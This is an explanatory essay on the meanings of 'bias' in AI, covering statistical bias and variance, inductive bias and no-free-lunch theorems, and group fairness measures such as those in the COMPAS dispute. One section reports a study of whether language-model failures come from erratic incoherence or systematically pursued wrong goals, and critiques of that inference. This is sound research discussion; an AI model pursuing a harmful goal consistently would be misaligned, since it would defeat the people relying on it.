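# What "bias" means in AI systems: its senses, its dimensions and its links to human judgement

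## The word "bias" and the systems it is applied to

In writing about artificial intelligence, "bias" can mean a systematic error in a system's estimates, an assumption a learning program needs before it can generalise from its data, a difference in how a system treats social groups, a quirk in a model's answers that resembles a known quirk of human judgement, or a lean towards one political side. A system can have one of these properties without the others, and reducing one can make another worse. Statisticians, engineers, psychologists, lawyers and journalists each brought their own use of the word to AI and now apply it to the same systems, often in the same argument.

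The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, uses four invented cases to show how widely the word applies. In each, a woman called Mary is rejected by a graduate programme in mathematics. Mr. T, who has written books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract thought, turns her down. Ms. O professes equal treatment but rejects Mary as somehow less suitable, for reasons she never states and could not defend if pressed. Another programme uses MatGPT, software that rejects Mary after learning from records of which admitted students went on to successful careers in mathematics, most of them men. Dr. R avoids all information about gender, looks only at standardised test scores, and rejects Mary because hers are low.

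Over many applicants, each of the four would reject women more readily than men, and this pattern is what they have in common. They can't all share a belief about women, since only Mr. T would admit to one and MatGPT may contain only a measure of how closely one file resembles another. Nor can they all be using Mary's gender, because Dr. R never sees it. All four reject her, but evaluators reject men too, and a single rejection is evidence of very little.

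People disagree about whether a pattern is enough to call Dr. R's evaluation biased. Johnson's case for including Dr. R is conditional. If women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, and if that inequality also explains why Dr. R's rule screens them out, then the evaluation has a gender bias even though Dr. R has no prejudice. Someone could accept all these facts and reasonably reply that the bias lies in the schooling, or in the test, and that Dr. R merely read the scores correctly. The two sides agree about Mary and the scores, but disagree about which thing to call biased and what to compare it with.

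### The parts of a learning system

MatGPT is imaginary, but most working systems have the same parts. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) illustrates them with a bank that wants a program to recommend which loan applications to accept. The bank starts with past applications as examples. Each example has features, such as income, property, family status, credit history, gender and criminal record, and a label, which is the recorded answer the program should learn to reproduce (1 for "approve", 0 for "reject"). A learning method searches for a function *f* that turns an applicant's features *x* into a number *f*(*x*) close to the label *y*. A common measure of closeness is the sum of the squared gaps, (*f*(*x*) − *y*)², over all the examples. Training is the search for the function that makes this sum as small as possible. In a neural network, training adjusts a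 very large set of numbers, called weights. The resulting function is the trained model.

For each new applicant, the trained model returns an output, often a probability. Someone at the bank usually sets a threshold for turning that output into a decision, so an application that the model classes as "approve" can still be rejected if its probability is below the threshold. Hellström and colleagues point out that this can hurt groups with few past examples, because the model is less certain about them. A user, such as a loan officer, may then follow, overrule or misread the recommendation.

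In MatGPT's case, the examples are students the department once admitted, and the label records whether they later had a successful career. That label depends on who hired and promoted them as well as on their mathematical talent. Rejected applicants have no label, because nobody knows how they would have done. If the department used to turn women away, few women appear among the past successes, and the learning method scores new applicants by their resemblance to those successes. Mary then gets a low score, even though no line of the program mentions women, because her file differs from the successful ones in whatever ways go with being a woman.

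Language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit the same scheme with some changes. In the first stage of training, the examples are stretches of text and the label is the next word or piece of a word, so nobody has to write labels by hand. The trained model outputs a probability for every possible next piece, and software builds an answer by picking one piece after another. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings. People compare or score its answers, and their ratings serve as a second sort of label, which training uses to shift the weights towards the kind of answer they preferred. The finished model may serve thousands of purposes, so there is often no single decision to check, like the bank's yes or no.

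People use "algorithm" for almost any of these parts, which causes confusion. In the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) distinguishes three meanings of the word: bare mathematics, a set of rules for a particular task, and a whole computer system in its social setting. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that came before the US Congress in 2019, uses the word in its title, but its text concerns automated decision systems. People who find it absurd that an algorithm could be biased tend to mean the mathematics, while their critics tend to mean the system.

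Stinson prefers the middle scope, rules for a task, because whether a rule is biased depends on the task. Alphabetical order is harmless for sorting people into queues at a conference desk. But in 2020, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes and then ran short of teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait an extra two weeks to start. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. By Stinson's count from US census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Stinson also supervised an exam where the same rule had put about eighty students with Z surnames, all but one of them Asian, in a separate hall. That hall had the same desks and lighting as the others, so nobody was disadvantaged.

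### A tendency or a fault

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces "bias" to an Old French word for a slant, as in cloth cut on the diagonal. The word entered English through the game of bowls, in which unevenly weighted balls roll along a curve, and later came to mean a fault.

People still use "bias" neutrally when they talk about coins and dice. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, starts from the dictionary sense of a "bent or tendency" and observes that anyone can bias a coin by bending it slightly. Stage magicians use such coins to please an audience, but betting with one against people who think it is fair is a breach of trust. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, make the same point with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who hides the weighting from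 the other players cheats them, but students may build an identical die if their teacher has promised higher grades for sixes and allowed any method. The physical tendency is the same in both cases, so the wrong must come from what the other people involved expect and have agreed to.

In this neutral sense, a text generator without bias would be useless. Autocorrect favours "the" over "teh", and a chatbot that gave every word the same chance would, as Emory and Grossman note, produce random words. In the critical sense, "bias" is an accusation of prejudice or unfair preference, as in a headline about a biased hiring tool. An engineer who replies that all models are biased has switched, perhaps unknowingly, to the neutral sense and has not addressed the accusation.

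Two neutral definitions of bias differ slightly. Antony defines it as a tendency, while *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines it as deviation from a standard, with no blame implied. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a tendency whatever it is compared with, but it deviates only by comparison with a fair coin. People leave that comparison unstated because it is so familiar. A hiring tool has no such familiar comparison. Danks and London's definition is therefore more useful for AI, since speakers using it have to name the standard they are comparing the system with.

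Some philosophers doubt that the neutral sense exists. Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) distinguishes a pejorative sense from a non-pejorative one. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker objects that we should be suspicious of the very idea of a non-pejorative sense. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use is a misuse. The dispute matters little for machine learning. Engineers have used the word without implying blame for decades, and even if that began as a misuse, readers still have to work out which sense is meant.

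One engineering use has nothing to do with either. An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant *b* and passes the total through a function *a*, giving the output *a*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*). Engineers call *b* the bias term. It shifts the point at which the neuron responds. If *b* = −5, the weighted inputs must add up to more than 5 for the total to be positive. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) dates the name to ADALINE, an early network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960. A network with every bias term set to zero could still rank women below men. Complaints about a biased system more exactly concern the behaviour of the whole trained model, including these constants, although Emory and Grossman tell lawyers that they concern the weights and not the constants.

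### What a claim of bias leaves open

Even when "bias" does not mean a neuron's bias term, calling a system biased leaves seven questions open: what is biased, relative to which standard, how systematically, towards whom or what, where the bias comes from, what part human judgement plays, and whether the bias is objectionable.

Almost anything can be the bearer of a bias, the thing said to be biased. A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists coins, dice, ways of forecasting the weather, laws, judges, grandparents, perceptions and verdicts. In machine learning, the bearer may be the dataset, the learning method, the trained model, a single output, or the people or institution around them. Stinson recounts a quarrel from June 2020 about where the bias lay in a tool for sharpening blurred photographs, which had turned Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's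 chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and added that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson uses the Toronto schools to show that this explanation does not generalise, though it may well be right about the photographs. Correcting the data in the schools case would have meant giving children new surnames.

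The standard is whatever the bearer departs from or falls short of: a true value, a moral or legal norm, a rule of reasoning, or equal treatment. In an example from Danks and London, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of American speech and language pathologists, so both professions depart from the make-up of the population. Whether either departs from a moral standard depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and how people came to hold them, which the percentages do not show. The standard can also change with the intended use. A self-driving car that has learned only from Pittsburgh traffic may match Pittsburgh perfectly and still be biased as a driver for the whole United States. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) makes the more general point that what looks like bias in one setting may be deliberate alignment in another. Yet the standard is easy to leave out of a definition.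 *Bias by Design?* (2025) compares definitions from general AI and from healthcare, and finds that they tend to converge on three elements that do not include the standard: the source of the bias, the form it takes and those it affects.

How systematic a bias is and whom or what it favours are easily confused, but an example from basketball shows the difference. When an attacker runs into a defender who has stepped in the way, the foul is the defender's. Kelly describes a referee who calls such collisions at random and is therefore incompetent but not biased. The reviewer of Kelly's book adds a referee who always blames the attacker, equally often for both teams, and argues that this referee is also not biased, only consistently wrong. That intuition is strong when one thinks of teams, but the target of a bias can also be an answer, an option or a viewpoint. Someone studying the referee's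 calls as data would readily say that they lean towards one verdict.

*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) reports that reviews of the subject commonly look for sources of bias in the data, the model and the user's interaction with the system, with feedback between these. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias as preexisting, technical or emergent. Stinson separates the source of a bias from the question of who is to blame, since a skewed dataset does not show that the people who gathered it were careless, and programmers with the best intentions can build a biased model.

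Human judgement needs a separate question because people make judgements at several stages. Other people's judgements partly shaped the mathematicians' careers that MatGPT learned from, and somebody chose career success as the label. An admissions officer may trust the score too much. Whoever examines the program afterwards decides which differences count as bias, and may describe its errors in words that psychologists coined for people.

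Not every bias is objectionable. Hellström and colleagues remark that the whole purpose of a loan system is to treat applicants differently, and a rule that rejects people with very low incomes is technically the same operation as one that rejects an ethnic group. Lindloff and Siegert propose that a distinction is harmless when it is based on features relevant to the task. This test works for income, which is relevant to repayment, but it works less well when a feature that ought not to count happens to predict the outcome, a possibility that Danks and London raise. A bank might find that ethnicity improves its forecasts because it correlates with wealth that the application form does not record, but the better forecasts would not justify rejecting applicants for their ethnicity.

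## Bias as systematic error and bias as a learner's assumptions

Two technical senses of "bias" do not imply fault. In statistics, an estimator is a rule for estimating a quantity from data, and its bias is the difference between the average of its estimates over repeated samples and the true value. In machine learning, the inductive bias of a learning method is the set of assumptions that lead it to one generalisation rather than others that fit the data equally well. Engineers call both "bias", although a method can have a lot of one and little of the other.

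### Why a biased estimate can be the better one

Suppose a tutoring scheme raises test scores by 2 points on average, and a team that doesn't know this tries the scheme on 25 pupils. Individual gains have a variance of 100 (the average squared distance from the mean). The team uses the average gain in its sample as its estimate. If many teams repeated the study with new pupils, their sample means would scatter around 2 with a variance of 100/25 = 4, so a result of 0 or 4 would not be unusual. The sample mean has no statistical bias because these estimates would average out to the true value. A team that got 5 would still have used an unbiased estimator, and its error would be due to chance.

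To see how bias and variance add up to error, call the true value θ, one team's guess *g*, and the average of all the teams' guesses *ḡ*. A single miss has two parts:

*g* − θ = (*g* − *ḡ*) + (*ḡ* − θ)

Squaring both sides gives (*g* − *ḡ*)² + (*ḡ* − θ)² + 2(*g* − *ḡ*)(*ḡ* − θ). Averaging over all the teams removes the last term, because *ḡ* − θ is the same for every team and the gaps *g* − *ḡ* average to zero. The mean squared error is therefore the variance of the guesses plus the square of their bias.

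Predicting the gain of one new pupil adds a third term. That pupil's gain *y* differs from θ for reasons unconnected with the sample, and σ² is the variance of those differences:

average of (*y* − *g*)² = (*ḡ* − θ)² + average of (*g* − *ḡ*)² + σ²

The terms on the right are squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. No estimator can reduce the noise, because the sample contains no information about whether the new pupil will have a good or bad day.

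If a team halves its sample mean before reporting it, the halved means average 1 over many repetitions instead of the true 2, so the estimator has a bias of −1. Halving also divides the variance by four, from 4 to 1. The mean squared error is therefore (−1)² + 1 = 2, compared with 0 + 4 = 4 for the unbiased sample mean. Halving gives the better estimator here because it removes 3 units of variance and adds only 1 unit of squared bias. For a single new pupil the advantage is slight, 102 against 104, because the irreducible noise adds 100 to both errors.

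Whether halving reduces the error depends on the true effect and the size of the study. If the scheme raised scores by 6 points, the halved means would average 3 and the error would be 9 + 1 = 10, compared with 4 for the sample mean. Halving gives a larger error whenever the true effect is further than about 3.5 points from zero. It also does worse in a larger study. With 100 pupils, the variance of the sample mean falls to 1, while halving gives an error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, because more data reduce the variance but not this bias. The team doesn't know the true effect, so it can't check whether halving helps. It halves its result because it believes, perhaps from earlier studies, that tutoring schemes tend to have small effects.

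The error in people's judgements can be split in the same way. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define bias as the average error of a set of judgements and noise as unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to agree. If five valuers price a house worth £300,000 at about £270,000 each, they share a bias. If they say £240,000, £270,000, £300,000, £330,000 and £360,000, they have no bias on average, but a single valuation can still be wrong by as much as £60,000. Noise in this sense corresponds to the variance in the formula, not to the formula's irreducible noise, which is scatter in the outcomes themselves.

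An employer can measure this scatter by giving several people the same file and comparing their judgements, without knowing the right answer. To measure bias, the employer also needs a standard to compare the average judgement with.

### Splitting a language model's errors

A language model's answers to the same question also vary, because software picks each piece of text partly at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this variation to study whether models fail consistently, as a system pursuing a wrong goal would, or erratically. Classical studies of bias and variance train a model many times and compare the results. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and gave it the same task at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they put ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, one set at a time, and collected three answers for each set.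 Their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Squared distance, one of the paper's error measures, can be worked out for a question with four options, of which A is correct. Each answer is a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the rest. A model that always answers B has a squared bias of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that picks evenly among the four has a squared bias of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75, which gives 0.5. A model that answers A nine times in ten and B otherwise has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18, which gives 0.9. The best model has the highest error-incoherence because the measure is variance's share of the error, regardless of how large the error is.

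The tasks included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 500 real programming problems from SWE-bench, where the researchers recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion weights, all 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. Across the tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could mean that hard questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also split each question's answers at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

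Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

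The distinction between bias and variance matters in practice because averaging reduces variance but not bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging repeated answers therefore helps when a model's answers vary, but not when it makes the same error every time.

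In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues concluded that as tasks get harder, failures come more from incoherence and less from systematic misalignment. The blogger RobertM disputes this inference in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent, while a rock is perfectly coherent, and that neither fact is much evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a harmful goal. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had studied only how consistent errors are from one sample to the next. RobertM is right about the inference, and I think most statisticians would agree, but his objection doesn't refute the measured trend in incoherence with reasoning length.

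*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* raises a further objection, about why longer answers are less consistent. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument could support any of them. Long answers would then vary more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. Splitting the answers at the median length doesn't rule this out, so the cause of the correlation between length and inconsistency remains open.

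### The assumptions a learner needs

The machine-learning sense of "bias" goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict agreement with the examples (quoted by Gordon and desJardins). This definition does not involve a true value or an error. In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney (1996) explains that bias covers the language in which a method can express its conclusions, the way it searches through them, and its test for whether a conclusion fits the data.

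Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to explain why such assumptions are needed. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and the task is to predict from these features whether it will be tasty. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A complete rule classifies each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

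Suppose someone has tried five kinds. All four kinds of cold bowl were nasty, and the hot, dull bowl without a smell was tasty. The three untried kinds are all hot, and each could be tasty or nasty, so 2³ = 8 of the 256 rules still fit the observations. For any one of the untried kinds, four of these rules predict "tasty" and four predict "nasty". This is a case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits more than one conclusion.

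A learning method needs something other than the data to break the tie. If it can express only rules that depend on a single feature, it has six candidates, two for each of the three features. Only "hot bowls are tasty" fits the five observations, and it predicts that all three untried kinds are tasty. A method that treats every unfamiliar kind as nasty fits the observations equally well and predicts that all three are nasty. A majority vote among the eight surviving rules would not help, because they split four to four on each untried kind.

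An assumption can be absolute, or evidence can override it. Turney takes this distinction from Rendell, who called the two kinds exclusive and preferential. Suppose the next bowl is hot, dull and reeking, and turns out nasty. A method limited to single-feature rules then has no rule that fits. A method that prefers simple rules to complicated ones can still adopt "hot bowls without a smell are tasty". Some philosophers have built a general account of bias on this tie-breaking role.

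### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned the oatmeal problem into a general result. Any learning method makes three predictions about the untried kinds of bowl. Of the eight rules that could be true, one agrees with all three predictions, three agree with two of them, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. The average error is (0 + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ + 1)/8 = ½, the same as for tossing a coin, whatever the predictions were. Averaged evenly over all possible truths, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. This is the best-known of the no-free-lunch theorems.

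This result depends on giving all eight remaining rules the same weight, which assumes that the first five bowls carry no information about the other three. Nobody could learn anything under that assumption, so the result doesn't prove that no learning method is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this weighting. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need it, which is that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. So no such method is universal, but one may still be much better than another for the problems people actually have.

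In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) reads the theorems more carefully than popular accounts do. He uses the even average over possible worlds as a mathematical tool and does not recommend believing in it. But he argues that critics cannot dismiss the theorems just by pointing out that the real world is not so uniform, since they would still have to show that it departs from uniformity in a way that suits their favourite method. His example is cross-validation, in which an engineer holds back part of the data and picks the method that predicts it best. Picking the method that predicts it worst would win in just as many possible worlds. Everyone prefers cross-validation anyway, and Wolpert observes that nobody has written down the assumption about the world that would justify this.

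Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. These methods are mathematically guaranteed to do about as well as the best candidate allows. The assumption lies in the user's choice of candidates, which people can defend or attack for the problem at hand without first having to justify learning in general.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Real datasets compress very well, but almost all possible datasets are nearly incompressible: at most about one in 500,000 strings of ones and zeros of a given length has a program at least 20 digits shorter than itself. Neural networks also favour simplicity, even outside the field they were designed for. The researchers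 rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks built for photographs still learned the correct labels more readily than random labels. GPT-3, an early large language model, strongly favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and untrained language models with random weights showed a similar bias.

This explains why a few general-purpose designs now work for so many tasks. It is consistent with the theorems, which allow for the possibility that a method suits the world it is used in. The theorems don't justify any particular assumption, such as a hiring tool's bias against women.

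### Finding out what a trained model assumes

When a learner is limited to single-feature rules, its assumption is visible in its design. A large network's assumptions come partly from its design and partly from its earlier training, and nobody wrote them down. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test for them, which is to give a trained model many small, artificial datasets and see how it fills in the cases that the data leave open. A model that has learned the structure of a domain should fill in those cases in ways consistent with that structure.

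Their main test case was planetary motion. They trained a network with 109 million weights, small by current standards, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (an *R*² of 1 means the predictions capture all the variation in the true values). In Newton's mechanics, masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine a planet's future motion. The researchers therefore made 100 small datasets whose answers depended on these quantities in a simple way, and trained the network a little further on each. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different physical states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

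They then trained it to predict the force of gravity and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass and didn't include distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true physical state. The network had evidently learned to predict how orbits continue without acquiring an inductive bias towards the physics that produces them.

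An experiment with the board game Othello gave a similar result. One score measured whether a network treated two sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. A transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.703 after training on games and 0.708 without that training. When the researchers had networks predict the whole board, the networks often got pieces wrong but still had exactly the right set of legal next moves, which was all that predicting the next move had required.

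Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the assumptions and got a different outcome. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated, so this formatting decision acted as a poor assumption about space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. In Newton's mechanics, two successive positions are enough to work out the next one. When the network could use only two, the force of gravity could be read almost perfectly from its internal activity (*R*² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, the force could be read less accurately (about 0.9), but the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit could be read almost perfectly (0.998), as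 if the network were fitting a curve, as Kepler did.

These numbers don't show whether the restricted network would pass the original test. A quantity can be readable inside a network even if the network doesn't use it to generalise, which is why Vafa and colleagues had looked at behaviour. The network with 100 positions predicted orbits better. An assumption that suits Newton's physics is not necessarily the best one for forecasting from noisy data, so whether an inductive bias is correct depends on the task.

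### Strength and correctness

Turney's paper connects the two technical senses. The strength of an inductive bias is how far it narrows the possible conclusions, and its correctness is whether it lets the method reach the right one. Assuming that a single feature determines whether oatmeal is tasty is a strong bias, because it cuts the candidate rules from 256 to 6. It is correct only if tastiness depends on one feature.

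In Turney's simplest model, a learner guesses whether something is 0 or 1. It has one recorded example, which is wrong with probability *p*, and a built-in expectation of strength *s*. With probability *s* the guess follows the expectation, and otherwise it copies the example. The size of the statistical bias is then (1 − *s*)*p* if the expectation is correct and (1 − *s*)*p* + *s* if it is wrong. With examples that are wrong 10% of the time, Turney's formulas give these results:

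| Built-in expectation | Statistical bias (size) | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Half strength, correct | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| Half strength, wrong | 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.55 |
| Full strength, correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full strength, wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A strong, correct assumption lowers both statistical bias and variance, so reducing one doesn't always increase the other. In the worst case, a strong assumption is wrong and the learner makes the same mistake every time, with zero variance. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show whether an assumption is well founded or a prejudice.

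Halving the sample mean also builds in a moderately strong assumption that the effect is small, because it pulls every guess towards zero. The true effect is 2, so the assumption is only roughly correct, and halving adds some statistical bias while removing more variance. A team that ignored its data and always answered "2" would be making the strongest possible assumption and, by luck, would have no error.

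A strong bias is risky unless it happens to be correct. Turney simulated populations of learners whose biases evolved over 10,000 generations, with 1% of the examples wrong. With bias strength fixed at 0.75, progress took 6,282 generations to appear, compared with one generation at 0.25. But the strongly biased population ended up fitter, scoring 0.91 against 0.77 out of a maximum of 1. Populations whose bias strength started at zero and rose gradually did best, at 0.98. Turney concludes that a learner should start with weak biases and strengthen them as it finds out which are right.

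### A target taken as given

In all of these cases, somebody has already decided what counts as the right answer, whether it is a pupil's gain, a planet's position or option A. Statistical bias measures the distance from that target, and an inductive bias is correct if it helps a method reach it. Low statistical bias or a correct inductive bias is therefore not evidence that the target is a good one.

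Suppose MatGPT, the imaginary admissions program, has to predict the decisions of selectors who for years turned down women with excellent files. Over repeated samples, its predictions could match the selectors' real rejection rates exactly, so it would have no statistical bias. Its assumption that future selectors will decide like past ones could be both strong and correct, and the program would still reject Mary. If an engineer adjusted it to treat her file as it would a man's, its predictions would move away from the recorded decisions and its statistical bias would increase.

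Hägele and colleagues come closest to questioning the target. They divide bias into a model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its developers intended. The second part includes mismatches between a label and the quality someone wants to measure, as when a developer who wants to find mathematical talent trains on past decisions because those records are available. But if a department wants to keep rejecting women, the training objective matches its intention, so the objection has to come from a standard outside the calculation, such as equal treatment.

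## Bias as a difference between groups

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats, serves or portrays social groups. People who call MatGPT biased even when it reproduces the selectors' decisions perfectly are using this sense of the word, because they are comparing the women with the men. The standard is that the system should treat two groups alike in some respect. There are several such respects, and a system that treats the groups alike in one usually treats them differently in another.

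### Measuring the difference

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend. Of 1,000 defendants in group A, 500 go on to reoffend; of 1,000 in group B, 200 do. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. Each defendant falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the tool flagged them and whether they reoffended.

| | Flagged, reoffended (TP) | Flagged, did not (FP) | Not flagged, reoffended (FN) | Not flagged, did not (TN) |
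|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 |
| Group B | 140 | 60 | 60 | 740 |

The letters stand for true and false positives and negatives. The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 7.5% |
| Miss rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 30% | 30% |
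| Predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 70% | 88% |

Equal selection rates would mean that the tool flags the same share of each group, whatever its members go on to do. Equal error rates, which researchers call equalised odds, require both the false-positive rate and the miss rate to match across groups. The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend that the tool flagged. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that turn out wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry gives as its definition. Both are 30% in group A, but in group B the false-positive rate is 7.5% and the share of flags that are wrong is 30%.

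Equal predictive value means that a flag is right equally often in both groups. Calibration is a similar requirement for tools that output a probability. Among the members of group *g* who receive the score *s*, a share *s* should turn out to have the trait:

P(reoffends | score = *s*, group = *g*) = *s*

If 100 people in each group get a score of 0.3, about 30 in each should reoffend.

Selection rates are the easiest of these to check, because checking them doesn't require knowing how people later turn out. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues compared selection rates for 4 million real job applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. By the standards of US employment law, 25.87% of the applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their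 group. Earlier studies had found very little adverse impact because they pooled the vendor's data across positions. For example, screening might advance 10% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants for one job, and 30% and 20% for another. If both jobs attract the same number of applicants from each group, the pooled rate is 20% for both groups, even though a Black applicant for the first job is half as likely to advance as a white applicant.

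### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk score that many US states and localities have used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It predicts reoffending from answers to a series of questions, and race is not among its inputs. In 2016 the news website ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants later did. The tool's overall error rate was roughly the same for Black and white defendants, but it falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants, and it mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants.

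The company behind COMPAS, Northpointe, defended it with a different comparison: a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both sides were right about the numbers. ProPublica started from people who had stayed out of trouble and compared their scores, while Northpointe started from people with the same score and compared what they did next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the old maxim of treating like cases alike is no help here, since either side can appeal to it. (Both sides also took recorded reoffending as the truth, which is open to question because the records depend partly on whom the police arrest.)

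### Why the measures conflict

Call a group's base rate *p*, the tool's predictive value *v* and its miss rate *m*. The tool catches a share 1 − *m* of the people who reoffend, so true positives make up *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. A predictive value of *v* means that there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate *f*:

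*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

In the example, *v* is 0.7 and *m* is 0.3 for both groups, so the product of the last two factors is 3/7 × 7/10 = 0.3. The false-positive rate is therefore 30% for the group with a base rate of 50%, where *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, and 7.5% for the group with a base rate of 20%, where *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1/4.

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, *p* is the only term on the right-hand side that can differ, and *f* rises with it. For a tool that correctly flags anyone at all, the only exception is *v* = 1, which means that it never raises a false alarm.

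Forcing the false-positive rates to match makes the groups differ instead in how often a flag is right. Suppose the court adjusts the tool until it flags 30% of the people in group B who would not reoffend, and keeps the miss rate at 30%. It now flags 140 people in group B who reoffend and 240 who don't. A flag is right 37% of the time in group B and 70% of the time in group A, so a judge who reads it the same way for everyone will be much too harsh on group B.

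Equal selection rates are even harder to combine with accuracy. A perfect predictor would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. If the court required 350 flags in each group, at least 150 of the flags in group B would be false alarms, because only 200 people in that group reoffend.

Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof of this kind of conflict soon after the ProPublica article, as did Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Johnson notes in *Algorithmic Bias* that researchers take the result to cover human predictors as well. A judge working from intuition faces the same conflict, so replacing the software with a person would not remove it.

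### Which of the differences is the bias

In the example, people who would stay out of trouble are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, and a flag may mean months in jail. But any imperfect tool with the same predictive value and miss rate in both groups would produce a gap like this when base rates differ. So the gap alone is poor evidence that the tool handles the two groups differently.

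The consequences of being flagged matter too. Sandra Mayson and David Grant, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites on this point, consider a risk score that decides who receives helpful services instead of who goes to jail. The table of counts would be the same, but the 150 false positives in group A would be people getting help they didn't strictly need, and group A would have little to complain about.

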